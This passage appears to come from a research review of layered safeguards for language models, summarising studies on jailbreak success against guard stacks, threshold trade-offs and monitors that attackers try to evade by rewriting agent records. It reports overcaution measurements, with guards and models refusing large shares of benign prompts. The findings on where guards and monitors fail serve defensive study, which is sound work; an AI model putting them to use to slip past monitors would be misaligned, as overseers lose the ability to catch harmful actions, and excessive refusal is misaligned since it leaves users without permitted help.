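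Both models are small and date from 2023, and each attack consists of a single prompt, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current commercial stack or a long conversation. The success rates also depend on automated grading. In a sample weighted towards difficult cases, a human reader counted 494 of 618 answers as harmful, while the automated graders counted 402. Using the human labels where available raised the measured attack success rate by up to 6 points per safeguard but didn't change the conclusion about pairs.

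The tests of Anthropic's production system by human attackers were more realistic, but they show only how hard the whole stack was to beat. They don't show how much each layer contributed or how a different threshold would have changed the results.

### Moving thresholds while under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed kept every threshold fixed, so their results can't separate the effect of loose settings from that of weak detectors. To separate the two, researchers would have to set a whole stack to several total false-positive rates, run a new attack at each rate, and do the same for the stack's best single layer. No study from 2026 appears to have done this.

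*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an assembled stack against adaptive attacks. It tested guards for models that read both text and images, using eleven attacks that disguise a harmful request. With the best guard on the main model, a single attack reached fewer than one in five goals on average, but at least one of the eleven attacks worked for 66% of goals.

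They moved the thresholds of five guards through their whole range, one guard at a time. They measured false refusals on a particularly hard part of OR-Bench, where the model refused 26% of prompts even without a guard. With total refusals limited to 35%, the best setting for four of the five guards was to block nothing. Only Llama Guard 3 had a useful setting, and it still let the attacker reach 57% of goals. Raising the limit to 60% hardly helped, as no guard kept the attacker below 56% of goals. For most of these guards, loosening the threshold enough to satisfy users would have removed all the protection.

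The attack prompts stayed the same at every threshold. An attacker who adapted to each setting could probably do better, so the real trade-off may be worse than measured here. But adapting can also weaken an attack. When Zhang and colleagues let an attacker revise its prompts up to eight times against one of their defences, it got answers for 85% of goals but harmful answers for only 25%. Many of the revised requests had become harmless.

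Zhang and colleagues also found one combination that improved protection without adding false refusals. It used two unlike defences that failed on almost entirely different goals. The share of goals reached fell from 43% to 30%, while false refusals stayed at about 84%. This supports the view that combining different kinds of defence can improve protection without raising false refusals. However, the finding covers only one guard and one model, the result is statistically borderline (p = 0.04), and no product could tolerate such a high refusal rate on ordinary requests.

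*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for single monitors. Its monitors read records of what an AI agent has done, and an attacker could rewrite each record up to five times after learning why the monitor had flagged it. The attacker evaded the monitors while keeping the harmful content in at most 5 of 40 cases at any threshold the researchers used. However, the attacker could only edit stored records, not change how the agent carried out the task.
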